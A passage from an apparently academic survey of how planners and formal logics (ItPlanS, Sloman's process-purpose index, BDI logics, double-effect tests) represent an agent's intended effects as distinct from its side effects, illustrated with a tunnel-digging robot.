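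### One action for different effects

Geib thought that planners' descriptions of actions often include purposes that belong elsewhere. *Intentions in Means-End Planning* (Geib, 1992) gives the example of unstacking block X from block Y. The hand moves to X, grasps it, lifts it, carries it to the table and lets go. At the end, X is on the table, Y is clear and the hand is empty.

If the agent only wants Y to be clear, it has succeeded once it has lifted X, even if the last two movements go wrong. Conditions that guarantee the whole sequence are then too strict. If the agent wants Y clear, its hand empty and its hand at table height, a single unstacking can achieve all three goals, even if X slips out of the hand and breaks. What counts as success therefore depends on why the agent is unstacking the block on this occasion.

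Geib gives a simpler example in *CLiFF Notes* (Stone and Levison, 1995), a collection of research summaries. When an agent opens its hand, the object it is holding is stacked if something is underneath it, but otherwise falls and may break. He complains that existing planners need separate actions for stacking and dropping, although the movement is the same. Štěpánková and Havel's incidental phenomena had already offered one way to avoid this duplication, by letting a planner use one action for different effects in different conditions.

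Geib's own solution was a planner called ItPlanS, which he tried out in three settings, including a two-handed blocks world and short-order cooking. Its descriptions of actions have no preconditions and no preset goal. Each intention on its list has five parts:

- what the agent intends;
- an identifying number;
- whether the agent has to achieve it once or keep it true;
- which of several methods the agent is using;
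- the action that the agent is using to satisfy it.

The purpose belongs to each use of an action. A robot could use Dig for the goal "tunnel from A to B" on Monday and for "gold in the basket" on Tuesday, with the same description of Dig both times. If Dig produces a tunnel but no gold on both days, it succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday.

When an entry can be deleted depends on whether the robot intends to achieve something or to keep it true. If the robot has to fetch an object, ItPlanS deletes the intention to go to the object once the robot has reached it. But ItPlanS keeps the intention to have control of the object until the robot has brought it back, so if the robot drops the object on the way, ItPlanS makes the robot pick it up again.

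ItPlanS also has a list of *negative intentions*, which are actions the agent is committed to not taking and states it is committed to not causing. Before it acts, it simulates the action on a small model of the relevant objects and checks the result against this list. If the indifferent robot had "vault broken" on its list, ItPlanS would find a conflict and have to resolve it before the robot could dig, even though the damage would still be a side effect. Geib considers an action that achieves its intention but violates a negative one undesirable rather than a failure, so a program has to check for success and for harm separately.

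ItPlanS can also choose an action for its side effect. Geib imagines a left-handed robot that can crush blocks only with its right hand. The robot would normally pick up a block with its left hand, but if its next intention is to crush the block, ItPlanS chooses the right hand because crushing requires the block to be there. Having the block in the right hand is then more than a by-product, because it is the reason ItPlanS chose that hand.

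### Sloman's process-purpose index

ItPlanS goes through its intentions in a fixed order and works on the first unsatisfied one. Sloman wanted a system that could do several things at once and change course when one unexpectedly helped or hindered another. He described it in chapter 6 of his 1978 book, an early version of which dates from 1972, before Sussman finished HACKER.

The system keeps its purposes in a *motivational store*, together with its preferences, principles, plans and descriptions of situations to avoid. All of these are available at any time, whereas only the latest goal on a stack is accessible. Many purposes may not yet have led to any action, perhaps because their priority is low, they conflict with a principle or no opportunity has arisen. The lucky robot's wish for gold, which had no natural place in PLANNER, fits easily in this store.

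A *process-purpose index* then links the purposes to what the system is doing. Its pointers run both ways, so the system can look up the processes a purpose has started and the purposes behind a process. Each entry is for a particular run of a procedure, not the procedure itself. In Sloman's example, someone plays two games of chess at once, using the same strategy in both. If one opponent's move ruins the strategy, the player has to abandon it in that game but can continue with it in the other.

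*Monitors* are processes that watch for new information inside and outside the system. Some are simple and always active, such as one that listens for the system's own name. The system sets up others for a special reason, as we might watch for irritation in somebody we know to be difficult. One general monitor, particularly important for the index, compares each new belief with the unfulfilled purposes, or at least the most important ones, to see whether the new fact satisfies or obstructs any of them. More specialized monitors can check whether a purpose has become unexpectedly easy or hard to achieve, whether there is now a better way to achieve it, and whether two purposes now conflict.

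The system has to update the index whenever it starts, changes or stops a process, and whenever a process sets up a subgoal or turns out to serve another purpose as a side effect. It also has to update the index when a reason disappears, as in Sloman's example of a stone meant to kill two birds when one turns out to be dead already.

The following pseudocode is a reconstruction of the main rules. Sloman wanted detailed records of the system's actions and their effects, but the log format is this report's addition.

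```
MOTIVES   purposes that the system has not yet achieved or given up
INDEX     pairs (process, purpose)
LOG       new facts, with their causes and what each cause was for

start(a, p):                     # begin process a for purpose p
    add (a, p) to INDEX
    run a

also_serves(a, q):               # a turns out to help with q too
    add (a, q) to INDEX

subgoal(a, s):                   # process a needs s
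    add s to MOTIVES, with a note that a set it up

report(f):                       # a monitor reports a new fact f
    add f to the store of beliefs
    c = the process that caused f, if the system can tell
    add (f, c, all purposes of c in INDEX) to LOG
    for each p in MOTIVES:
        if f shows that p is true:      close(p)
        if f shows that p is at risk:   look for a new plan for p

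close(p):                        # p is true, or the system gives it up
    remove p from MOTIVES
    for each process a with (a, p) in INDEX:
        remove (a, p) from INDEX
        if INDEX has no other pair for a:
            stop a
            close each subgoal that only a had set up
```

Sloman offered a sketch rather than a working program. He writes that a team of experienced programmers could not build the system from his "ludicrously brief" specification, and that the computing systems then used in artificial intelligence were too small. His group later developed SimAgent, a toolkit for building agents, at the University of Birmingham, and in a 2004 note he traces many of its features to requirements in this chapter. That supports the usefulness of the general design but does not test the index itself.

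### The index and the lucky robot

Sloman's own illustration of the index is a case in which a process for one purpose, P1, accidentally achieves another, P2. We can run the lucky robot through it if we give the robot a third goal:

- P1: a cable from A to B
- P2: gold in the basket
- P3: a report on the soil along the route

The robot still has no plan for getting gold, but it is looking for one. While it digs, a process called Search goes through old mining records to find a promising site. Another process, Sample, tests the soil, both to look for traces of gold and to inform the report. The gold then falls into the basket, where a sensor detects it.

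| Process | Purposes before the gold falls | Purposes afterwards | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | P1 | P1 | Continues |
| Search | P2 | None | Stops |
| Sample | P2 and P3 | P3 | Continues |

The monitor reports "gold in the basket", and the system logs this fact with its cause (Dig) and Dig's only purpose (P1). It then compares the fact with the motivational store, finds that P2 is true and closes it. Search has no other purpose, so it stops. Sample has a second purpose, the soil report, so it continues. Dig was never indexed under P2, so closing P2 does not affect it.

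The system uses the state test to decide what to stop, as PLANEX did. Its log also contains the information required for the purpose test. The log does not list P2 among the purposes of Dig, so the robot fails that test for the gold. The robber robot's log would list the gold among Dig's purposes.

The same comparison can detect an unwelcome accident. If the cable robot's motivational store included "buildings damaged" as a situation to avoid, a report of a hole in the vault floor would match it, even though none of the robot's goals involve the vault. The system could then stop digging or call its owner.

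### Learning from accidents

After an unexpected success, Sloman's system would review its records to see whether it could have predicted the success and planned for it. If the lucky robot had no information about the vault, its planning was not at fault, and it should add the vault to its map. But if its memory already contained a map of the vault and the planner never looked at it, the robot should change the way it searches for plans.

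The index makes this review possible by showing that the gold came from a process with a different purpose. Without it, the robot might conclude that its search through the mining records had worked, because Search was the process looking for gold when the gold arrived. Sloman thought one of the main reasons to run several processes at once was to let a system learn from accidental interactions between them. Having several purposes in mind also helps. In his example, someone looking for both a screwdriver and cutlery is more likely to see that a table knife could turn a screw than someone looking only for a screwdriver.

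After one accident, the robot may not know whether digging elsewhere would bring gold. Sloman would let the system add such questions to its store of purposes, where they might lead to experiments or match a later discovery. The robot might eventually compare this tunnel with others and find that gold fell only where there was a vault.

All this requires the system to keep information it has no obvious use for. A robot that had thrown away its record of the route could not work out later that it had been under a bank. But the system cannot keep everything permanently, because storage and searching become impractical. Sloman later warned that unrestrained learning from accidents can seriously drain resources.

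### When the index is out of date

Errors in the index can make the system continue or stop the wrong actions. If the system fails to close P2 when the gold arrives, Search will continue and may send the robot to dig for gold it no longer needs. If it never recorded that Sample also serves the soil report, it will stop Sample along with Search, and the owner will not get the report. Sloman speculates that faults in the procedures that update the index might explain some pathological states of mind.

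A robot's purpose can change during an action. Suppose the lucky robot is halfway through its tunnel when the owner cancels the cable and, at the same moment, the robot receives a new map showing a vault ahead. It keeps digging, but now to get the gold, so the index should replace (Dig, P1) with (Dig, P2). Otherwise, the robot will wrongly report that it is digging to lay a cable.

Even a correct update loses something. Once the system has replaced the entry, the index alone would suggest that the robot had been digging for gold from the start. To explain the first half of the tunnel, the system needs a dated history:

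| Period | Purpose of Dig |
|---|---|
| From A to the halfway point | Cable |
| From the halfway point to the vault | Gold |

SHRDLU stores one reason for each event, which would not be enough here. The system would have to split the digging into two events or record when each reason applied.

### Costs and limits

A pair in the index does not show how much a purpose matters, or whether that purpose alone would have justified the action. If Dig serves both the cable and the gold, the index contains two pairs, and under the simple rule the robot keeps digging when only one of them disappears. If the cable alone justified the tunnel and the gold was a bonus, the robot is right to continue after losing the gold. But if neither purpose would have justified the tunnel without the other, the robot should reconsider when it loses either one.

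The rule for stopping processes also needs exceptions. A process that holds a gate open should not stop as soon as the gate is open, because its purpose is to keep it open. Geib's distinction between achieving something and keeping it true would cover this case. Other processes are unsafe to abandon halfway. A robot that stops digging while the ceiling needs support may cause more damage than one that finishes an unnecessary tunnel.

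Monitoring takes more computation as facts and purposes multiply. With 200 purposes and 1,000 new facts a minute, comparing every fact with every purpose takes 200,000 comparisons a minute. A simple comparison may also miss that a fact is relevant to a purpose. If the basket sensor reports only that the basket is 12 kilograms heavier, the system has to infer that the extra weight is gold, because none of its purposes refer to weight. Sloman accepts that a general monitor has to use crude methods and will miss things. People miss things too. Someone reading a typed page, for example, does not usually notice that the letters also form vertical columns.

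A purpose record covers only the effects that a person or system checks for. The cable robot's record can support the claim that the robot was not digging for gold, but without a sensor in the robot's basket, an inspector would have to find the gold some other way.

Finally, a program may write a record and never use it. PLANEX never used its triangle tables to check which step had produced a fact. A designer could also attach the label "for the cable" to every Dig command by default, and the label would appear even when a robber robot was digging. To find out whether a record affects what a robot does, an engineer can change it and see what happens. If the engineer deletes the pair (Sample, P3) from the lucky robot's index before the gold falls, Sample should stop when the gold arrives. If Sample continues, something other than the index is controlling it. A record that fails this test is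 poor evidence of why the robot acted, though passing it doesn't settle whether the record amounts to an intention.

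## Intention as commitment in formal logic

The philosopher Michael Bratman explained intention by its role in an agent's later thinking and action. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he treated an intention as a commitment, which differs from a wish in kind and not only in strength. Payne (2013) quotes his example of a basketball game in *Practical Reasoning Agents*. A desire to play this afternoon competes with other desires, but an intention to play settles the question, and the player normally stops weighing the pros and cons.

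An intention also gives an agent further problems to solve. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, imagines someone who has to feed a family of four for a weekend. Intending to cook pasta on Saturday means working out how to get the ingredients, which may lead to a further intention to go to the grocery store. The intention also narrows the options, because the cook can ignore music stores while working on this plan and has to reject anything that would make Saturday's lunch impossible. It guides the cook's effort as well, so if the first store has no pasta, the cook tries another. Bratman thought that agents with limited time need such commitments because they cannot reconsider everything at every moment.

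### The two bombers

Bratman used these roles to separate intended effects from expected ones. His Terror Bomber plans to kill the children in a school in order to demoralize the enemy. His Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory next to the school and is just as sure that the explosion will kill the children.

Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when the school is full, but Strategic Bomber does not. If each considers a troop movement that would cause the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has to reject it because it would ruin his plan, while Strategic Bomber can order it and still bomb the factory. If the children move to another building while the planes are in the air, only Terror Bomber changes course. Strategic Bomber expects the deaths, but they play none of the roles of an intention in his thinking.

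The same signs distinguish two of the robots.

| Situation | Robber robot | Indifferent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Before the digging | Looks for a way to get the gold | Looks for a way to lay the cable |
| A cheaper route turns up that misses the vault | Rejects it | Takes it |
| The tunnel is finished, but no gold has fallen | Tries again, perhaps by drilling higher | Goes back for the cable |

Trying again is good evidence of an aim, but it isn't conclusive. A lucky robot with a map of the vault might dig only for the cable while expecting the gold as a welcome extra. If the gold then didn't fall, the robot might start looking for a way to get it, since gold is one of its goals. An observer who saw it drill at the vault floor might mistake this first attempt to get the gold for a second one.

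A harder objection concerns a Strategic Bomber who thinks about the children for a long time and decides to go ahead. He seems to have chosen a package that includes both the ruined factory and the deaths. If people intend everything they choose, he intends the deaths too. Bratman replied that a person can choose a package without intending everything in it. The person intends only the parts that go on to prompt planning, rule out other options and guide action. That seems right as an account of what the bomber will do next, but it doesn't settle how much we should blame him for his choice.

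### The side-effect problem

Researchers who tried to put Bratman's theory into logic soon had to decide whether an agent that intends *p*, and believes that *p* will bring about *q*, must also intend *q*. This is called the *side-effect problem* or the package deal problem. In the standard example, a dental patient may intend to have a tooth filled and believe that it will hurt without intending to be in pain.

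A simple logic of goals gives the wrong answer. Such logics commonly describe a mind by means of *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things might be. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. It selects some of these worlds as the ones it prefers, and its goals are whatever is true in all of those. For the indifferent robot, two worlds are enough:

| World the robot considers possible | Cable laid? | Gold in the basket? | Selected? |
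|---|---|---|---|
| It digs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It stays at A | No | No | No |

The cable is a goal because it is in every selected world, but the gold is in every selected world too, so it also counts as a goal. The robot cannot select a world with the cable and without the gold, because it doesn't consider any such world possible. To avoid this result, a logic has to require more for intention than truth in every selected world, or let the agent select worlds differently.

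### Cohen and Levesque's definitions

In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined an intention as a special kind of lasting goal. Their stories about a household robot called Willie, reprinted by Payne, show how hard it is to specify the right amount of commitment. When its owner asks for a beer, Willie agrees but never brings it, explaining that it had intended to but then decided to do something else. After a repair, Willie brings a beer even though the owner has said "never mind". After more work at the factory, it fetches the beer and deliberately smashes the bottle. Its specifications allowed it to drop a commitment that had become impossible, and smashing the bottle made this one impossible.

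Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definitions with the word CHOOSE where Cohen and Levesque wrote GOAL. With the original word, an agent *x* has a *persistent goal* that *p* if

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∧, ∨, ¬ | and, or, not |
| BEL(x, p) | x believes that p |
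| GOAL(x, p) | p is true in all the worlds that x has selected |
| LATER p | p is false now but will be true at some time |
| □p | p is true now and always will be |
| BEFORE(r, s) | if s ever comes true, r comes true first |

In words, the agent has *p* as a goal for the future and believes that *p* is not true yet. It will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true. This rules out Willie's first excuse. To let the owner cancel the order, Cohen and Levesque also allow a commitment that the agent may drop when some further condition fails, such as the owner wanting the beer. As long as Willie has the goal, the beer arrives in every world it has chosen. Willie believes that smashing the bottle would prevent this, so smashing the bottle cannot be part of what it has chosen.

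An intention to perform an action *a* is then a persistent goal with a particular content:

INTEND₁(x, a) = P-GOAL(x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS(x, a))?; a)).

HAPPENS(x, a) means that *x* is about to do *a*, and DONE(x, a) means that *x* has just done it. The semicolon means "followed by", and a question mark turns the statement before it into a test that succeeds only if the statement is true at that point. So the agent commits itself to having done *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do *a*.

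The belief condition is meant to exclude accidents. When the power failure made the electric gripper drop its crate, the program did not believe it was about to release the crate, so the drop cannot fulfil an intention to release it. The same condition excludes the case of Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens before he expects it to.

The definition for an intention to bring about a state *p* is longer, and it is easier to read if its two conditions have names:

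EXPECTS = BEL(x, ∃e′ HAPPENS(x, e′; p?))

ACCEPTS(e) = ¬GOAL(x, ¬HAPPENS(x, e; p?))

The intention is then

INTEND₂(x, p) = P-GOAL(x, ∃e DONE(x, [EXPECTS ∧ ACCEPTS(e)]?; e; p?)).

Here *e* is the course of action x actually takes, and *e′* is whatever course x believes it is about to take. Just before acting, x must believe that something it is about to do will end with *p* true. x's goals must also not rule out reaching *p* through *e*.

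The extra condition helps with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and he is so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. He believed he was about to do something that would end with his uncle's death. But in all the worlds he had selected, he killed his uncle at the house, not on the road, so the collision doesn't fulfil his intention.

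### What the belief leaves out

Suppose the lucky robot intends, in this sense, to bring it about that gold is in its basket. It must be committed to this, but it doesn't need a plan yet. When the gold falls in, the digging does not fulfil the intention, because the robot didn't expect the digging to end with gold in the basket. So far this agrees with the purpose test.

But the intention is still in force, because the robot has not yet done what it committed to doing. It now sets off for A, correctly believing that the gold will still be in the basket when it arrives. This drive meets every condition of the definition, since the robot did something, expected gold to be in the basket afterwards, and was right. Under the definition, then, the robot has "brought about" the gold by driving away from the vault.

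The definition requires only that *p* is true after the action, not that the action made it true. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, make the same objection with the example of someone who has breakfast just before sunrise and thereby counts as intending the sunshine. To fix this, they require the agent to believe that nobody else, including nature, will bring *p* about. This excludes the sunrise, but the condition concerns what the agent expects, so it still doesn't show which of the agent's actions produced the result.

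The logician Munindar Singh found other problems, which Creel and colleagues try to repair. One is that an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the goal is currently false, and the agent believes it has just done the action. If the robot digs one metre on purpose, it cannot dig the next metre on purpose. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each intended action to an expected outcome. A lumberjack who swings an axe repeatedly intends a deeper cut each time. They conclude that an agent should intend an action only to bring something about. Designers of planners had reached a similar position when they attached a purpose to each use of an action.

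### The dentist

Cohen and Levesque accept that pain is among the patient's goals in the weak sense of being true in all the worlds she has selected, but they argue that she isn't committed to it. Suppose that on her way to the dentist she hears of a new anaesthetic and stops believing that the filling will hurt. She can now select a world with a filling and no pain. She has dropped pain as a goal without believing either that she has felt it or that she never will. An agent cannot drop a persistent goal in this way, so pain was not a persistent goal, and she did not intend it.

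This explanation correctly reflects that we give up side effects without regret as soon as we find that we don't need them. But Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that it works only if the patient at some time stops believing that the filling will hurt. If she keeps that belief and goes through with the filling, pain remains among her goals until she believes that she is feeling it, so it meets all the conditions for a persistent goal.

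This has an odd consequence for two indifferent robots that have the same map and dig for the same reason. Halfway along, an engineer corrects one robot's map to show that the vault may be empty. That robot no longer expects the gold but doesn't rule it out, so it drops the gold as a goal without believing that it has the gold or that it never will. The other robot's map is on a chip that nobody can change, so it expects the gold until the gold falls. Under the definition, only the robot with the unchangeable map had a persistent goal of getting gold, and it had that goal even before the engineer corrected the other robot's map. But neither robot was ever digging for gold, and that fact cannot depend on a later correction to a map.

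### Rao and Georgeff's branching worlds

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff made intention a basic notion alongside belief and goal. Their approach is called *BDI*, for belief, desire and intention, and goals are the mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen to pursue. They treat a possible world as a tree with one past and a future that branches at each choice, whereas Cohen and Levesque treat it as a single line of events. A statement is *optional* if it is true on at least one path from the present and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them.

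An agent has three sets of such trees, one each for its beliefs, goals and intentions. It intends whatever is true in all of its intention worlds. Two rules connect the sets:

- for every belief world, there is a goal world that is a part of it, with some branches cut away;
- for every goal world, there is an intention world that is a part of it.

So the agent can only pursue what it believes to be possible. But the rules do not run the other way, and there may be goal worlds that are not part of any belief world. The indifferent robot could have these five worlds:

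| World | Part of | Cable if the robot digs? | Gold if the robot digs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief world b | – | Yes | Yes |
| Goal world g₁ | b | Yes | Yes |
| Goal world g₂ | No belief world | Yes | No |
| Intention world i₁ | g₁ | Yes | Yes |
| Intention world i₂ | g₂ | Yes | No |

If the intention worlds contain only the digging branch, both of them end with a cable, so the robot intends the cable. Only i₁ ends with gold, so the robot does not intend the gold. It still believes that the gold is inevitable if it digs, and it can make use of this belief, as a dental patient can pack a painkiller. It may even keep the belief for ever. In symbols, the formula

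INTEND(p) ∧ inevitable □BEL(inevitable □(p → q)) ∧ ¬INTEND(q)

can be true, which is what Cohen and Levesque's account did not allow.

This solves the problem as Rao and Georgeff stated it, since the logic no longer forces an agent to intend side effects. But the logic gives no way to determine which effects are side effects. We included the world g₂, with a cable and no gold, in the table because we already knew that the robot was not after the gold. To model the robber robot, we would leave out g₂ and i₂, and the gold would then be intended.

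The logic also treats means and side effects alike. The indifferent robot believes it cannot lay the cable without a tunnel. A modeller could add a world with a cable and no tunnel, and then the robot would not intend the tunnel either. For Bratman, intending an end puts pressure on the agent to adopt the means to it, so a theory of intention should treat the tunnel and the gold differently.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, addressed Bratman's related principle that it is reasonable to intend something without believing that you will succeed, but not while believing that you will fail. An assassin who fires from a great distance, expecting to miss, seems to be a counterexample. But belief in these logics has no degrees, so an assassin who thinks he has a small chance of success counts as unsure whether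 he will succeed, and he can therefore intend to kill.

### Success without action

Rao and Georgeff took the conditions for giving up an intention out of the definition of intention and put them in separate rules. They describe three kinds of commitment, each of which would make the robber robot behave differently after a failed attempt.

| Commitment | The robber robot intends to get the gold until |
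|---|---|
| Blind | it believes that it has the gold |
| Single-minded | it believes that it has the gold, or no longer believes that it can get it |
| Open-minded | it believes that it has the gold, or getting it is no longer one of its goals |

Their logic also distinguishes a failed attempt from no attempt. They point out that a thief who robs a bank, a thief who tries and fails, and a thief who never tries leave the world in three different states. An agent that intends to perform a basic action will attempt it, but the environment determines whether the attempt succeeds.

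Under all three kinds of commitment, the robot stops once it believes it has the gold, regardless of how the gold got there, which is the state test again. This also has a strange consequence for one of Rao and Georgeff's theorems. They assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and a blindly committed agent can give up an intention only by coming to believe it has achieved it. Such an agent will therefore inevitably come to believe this, and if its beliefs are always true, it will inevitably succeed.

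The proof does not depend on what the agent does. Rao and Georgeff themselves remark that the result is the same whether or not the agent acts intentionally. A robot that sat at A and waited for gold would be certain to get it if it was stubborn enough and never wrong. Singh made the same objection to a theorem of Cohen and Levesque's. Rao and Georgeff respond with another theorem, about single-minded agents that do only what they intend and keep their relevant beliefs as they act. Creel and colleagues add the assumption that agents do not put off acting forever. Both repairs bring action back into the argument by adding assumptions, but success still means that the goal has come true.

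### Konolige and Pollack's alternative

In "A Representationalist Theory of Intention" (1993), Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack argued that *normal modal logics*, in which an agent intends whatever is true in all of a set of worlds, are unsuitable for intention because they make an agent intend all the logical consequences of what it intends. If the cable robot intends "there is a cable from A to B", it also intends "there is a cable from A to B or there is gold in the basket", because the longer statement is true wherever the shorter one is. It even intends that one plus one is two. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this limitation and mention that a different semantics could partly remove it.

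Konolige and Pollack used a semantics of that type. They represent each intention separately by the set of possible futures in which it comes true, and the agent's intentions are a list of such sets. If we write [p] for the set of futures in which *p* is true, then

x intends p if and only if [p] is on x's list.

For the agent to intend *p*, the set of all futures in which *p* is true must itself be on the list. The indifferent robot's list contains the set of futures with a cable. Every future with a cable that the robot believes possible also has gold, but the set of futures with gold is a different set and isn't on the list. This avoids the side-effect problem without requiring a world that the robot considers impossible. The agent's intentions must still fit its beliefs, so there must be at least one future it considers possible in which they all come true.

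They also connect the intentions in a graph that shows which ones are means to others. The robber robot's graph would link the tunnel to the gold, and the indifferent robot's would link the tunnel to the cable. Much like the links in a planner's purpose record, these links capture the difference between the tunnel and the gold that Rao and Georgeff's worlds left out.

A drawback of Konolige and Pollack's account is that hardly any intention follows from another. *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* points out that we are often rationally required to intend the obvious logical consequences of what we intend. Someone who intends to ski at Zermatt surely intends to ski, but the two sets of futures differ, so the intention to ski would have to be listed separately. For a robot, this is probably a smaller problem than intending side effects. A designer can add a rule for obvious consequences,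 whereas an unwanted intention to get gold could make the robot reject a better route.

### What the running systems stored

While the logicians were working on definitions, Bratman, David Israel and Pollack outlined an agent design, later known as IRMA, in "Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" (1988). Cariani lists its four stores: beliefs, desires, intentions structured into plans, and a library of plans the agent knows. A filter removes any option that conflicts with the current intentions, so the agent spends no time on it. An override can put a promising option back for consideration, though the agent may still reject it. This check has to take less effort than full deliberation, or it would save nothing. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option looks good enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort.

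Georgeff and Amy Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) was another early design of this kind. Its first application was detecting faults on the Space Shuttle, according to Creel (2005), *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, the thesis behind the later paper of the same name. PRS had a database of current beliefs, a set of goals and a library of ready-made procedures. When it adopted a procedure for a goal, that procedure became an intention, and PRS stacked any procedures for its subgoals on top of it. A PRS intention was therefore quite close to PLANNER's stack of active goals, but PRS used its stacks while acting in the world, and could keep several at once and switch between them as events required.

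These programs stored short lists of symbols, not possible worlds, and an effect was intended only if a procedure had put it there as a goal. As in PLANNER, the indifferent robot's stack would contain the cable and the tunnel but not the gold, even if its database predicted that gold would fall. So the side-effect problem mainly affected people who wanted to describe such programs in logic. Rao and Georgeff (1995) report the common criticism that these logics lack complete sets of axioms and that computers cannot reason with them efficiently. Cohen and Levesque's theory, at least, was meant as a specification for designers, not for an agent to reason with.

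Programs often failed to meet the formal specifications of commitment. The usual standard is single-minded commitment, under which an agent keeps an intention until it has carried it out or believes it can't. But AgentSpeak, a programming language that Rao developed from systems like PRS, can drop a whole intention when one step fails. A robber robot written in AgentSpeak might drill once, find no gold and give up, unless the programmer had supplied another procedure to handle that failure. It would still have been drilling to get the gold, and its stack would have contained that goal during the attempt.

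## Testing intention by asking what the agent would otherwise have done

Even if a program keeps no record of its purposes, or keeps one that nobody trusts, we can learn about its aims by changing one detail of the situation and working out what would have happened. Duff tested the intention of the teacher who failed Pat's essay this way, by asking whether the teacher would still have achieved his aim if Pat had not minded the grade. Computer scientists have made such tests exact enough to apply to machines.

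### Deleting an effect from a plan

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, start with a finished plan and descriptions of its actions. To find out whether an effect was a means to a goal, they delete the effect from the descriptions, work through the plan again, and see whether the goal still comes true. If a step has become impossible, they skip it and go on to the next. In their definition, an effect *m* is a means to a goal *g* if

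- the original plan ends with *g* true, and
- deleting *m* from the effects of some of the plan's steps gives a plan that ends with *g* false.

For the indifferent robot's plan Dig, Return, Lay, the test gives these results:

| Effect deleted from Dig | What happens next | Is the cable laid? | Means to the cable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel from A to B | The robot is at B with no tunnel, so Return and Lay are impossible | No | Yes |
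| Robot at B | The robot is still at A, so it skips Return and goes on to Lay | Yes | No |
| Gold in the basket | Return and Lay go ahead as before | Yes | No |

The test that checks which effects later steps use made "robot at B" look like a reason for digging. The deletion test avoids this mistake because the plan would have worked without that effect.

Suppose the descriptions also include a hole in the vault floor, and gold falls whenever there is a hole. If we delete the hole from the robber robot's plan, the robot gets no gold, so the hole was a means. If we delete the hole from the indifferent robot's plan, the cable still gets laid, so the hole was a side effect.

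The test can be used instead of stored links between steps, but somebody still has to supply the goals. Like the earlier check, it also gives the wrong result for a lucky robot with a map, because it would count the hole as a means to the gold regardless of why the planner chose Dig.

The test refers to "some of the plan's steps" because two steps may have the same effect. Suppose a plan lights a room with both an electric lamp and a candle so that an object is visible. Deleting the light from only one step leaves the object visible, so we have to delete it from both. But deleting every occurrence doesn't always work. If a plan presses a lamp's toggle switch twice, deleting the effect of both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while deleting the effect of one changes it. The test therefore has to consider every combination of steps that have the effect. With 10 such steps there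 are 1,023 combinations, and with 30 there are more than a billion. One successful deletion proves that a harm was a means, but proving that it was not may require checking them all.

Lindner and colleagues adopted this definition because an earlier one, by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, depended too much on the order of the steps. It counted an effect as a means to a later effect if any step before the later one needed it. Suppose a robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, and then serves Bob first and Alice second. Serving Bob requires that he wants tea and comes before serving Alice, so the earlier definition counted his wish for tea as a means to Alice's getting hers, even though she would still get it if we deleted his wish.

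### The principle of double effect

Lindner and colleagues needed a definition of means for the *principle of double effect*, under which it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect but not as a means. An action has to meet five conditions:

1. The action itself is morally good or neutral.
2. The agent intends some good consequence.
3. The agent intends no bad consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to the agent's goal.
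5. The good consequences sufficiently outweigh the bad ones.

To apply the principle to plans, they give every action and fact a number for its moral value. They treat the planner's goals as what the agent intends, use the deletion test for the fourth condition, and interpret the fifth as requiring the values in the final state to add up to more than zero.

Their examples are two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it will kill one man. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a big man off a footbridge into its path. Both plans save five people and kill one, so both final states have the value 5 − 1 = 4. If we delete the death of the man on the side track, the five still survive, so his death was not a means. But if we delete the effect that leaves the big man dead on the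 track, the trolley runs on and kills the five. Pushing him therefore fails the fourth condition. It also fails the first, because Lindner and colleagues gave pushing a negative value of its own.

Suppose we value the cable at 10, the hole in the vault at −2 and the bank's loss of its gold at −4. Both the indifferent robot and the robber robot end with a total of 4. The indifferent robot's plan meets all five conditions. The robber robot's plan fails the third, because the loss of the gold is part of its goal, and the fourth, because the hole is a means to that goal.

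Passing does little to show that a plan is good, though, because the fifth condition requires only a positive total. The indifferent robot's plan would pass even if the robot could have avoided the vault by turning left.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, proposed a test that doesn't require a plan. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer the action it took had the outcome been guaranteed whatever it did. They assume the agent chooses the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of the possible results weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

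The rough test fails when an agent has two reasons to act and either would be enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and plants a bomb at the table where they will have lunch. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so the rough test implies that he intended neither death. The exact definition therefore lets us treat several outcomes as guaranteed at once, but no more than necessary.

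An agent that does *a* intends to affect an outcome *O* if there is a set of outcomes O′ that contains *O* and meets two conditions:

(a) Σ Pr(s) · u(s, a) ≤ max Σ Pr(s) · u(s, a′, O′ ← O′ₐ), where the maximum is over all a′ in REF(a);

(b) no smaller set inside O′ meets condition (a).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | One way the world might work, consisting of background facts and rules for what causes what |
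| Pr(s) | The probability that the agent gives to s |
| u(s, a) | The value to the agent of what happens if it does *a* in s |
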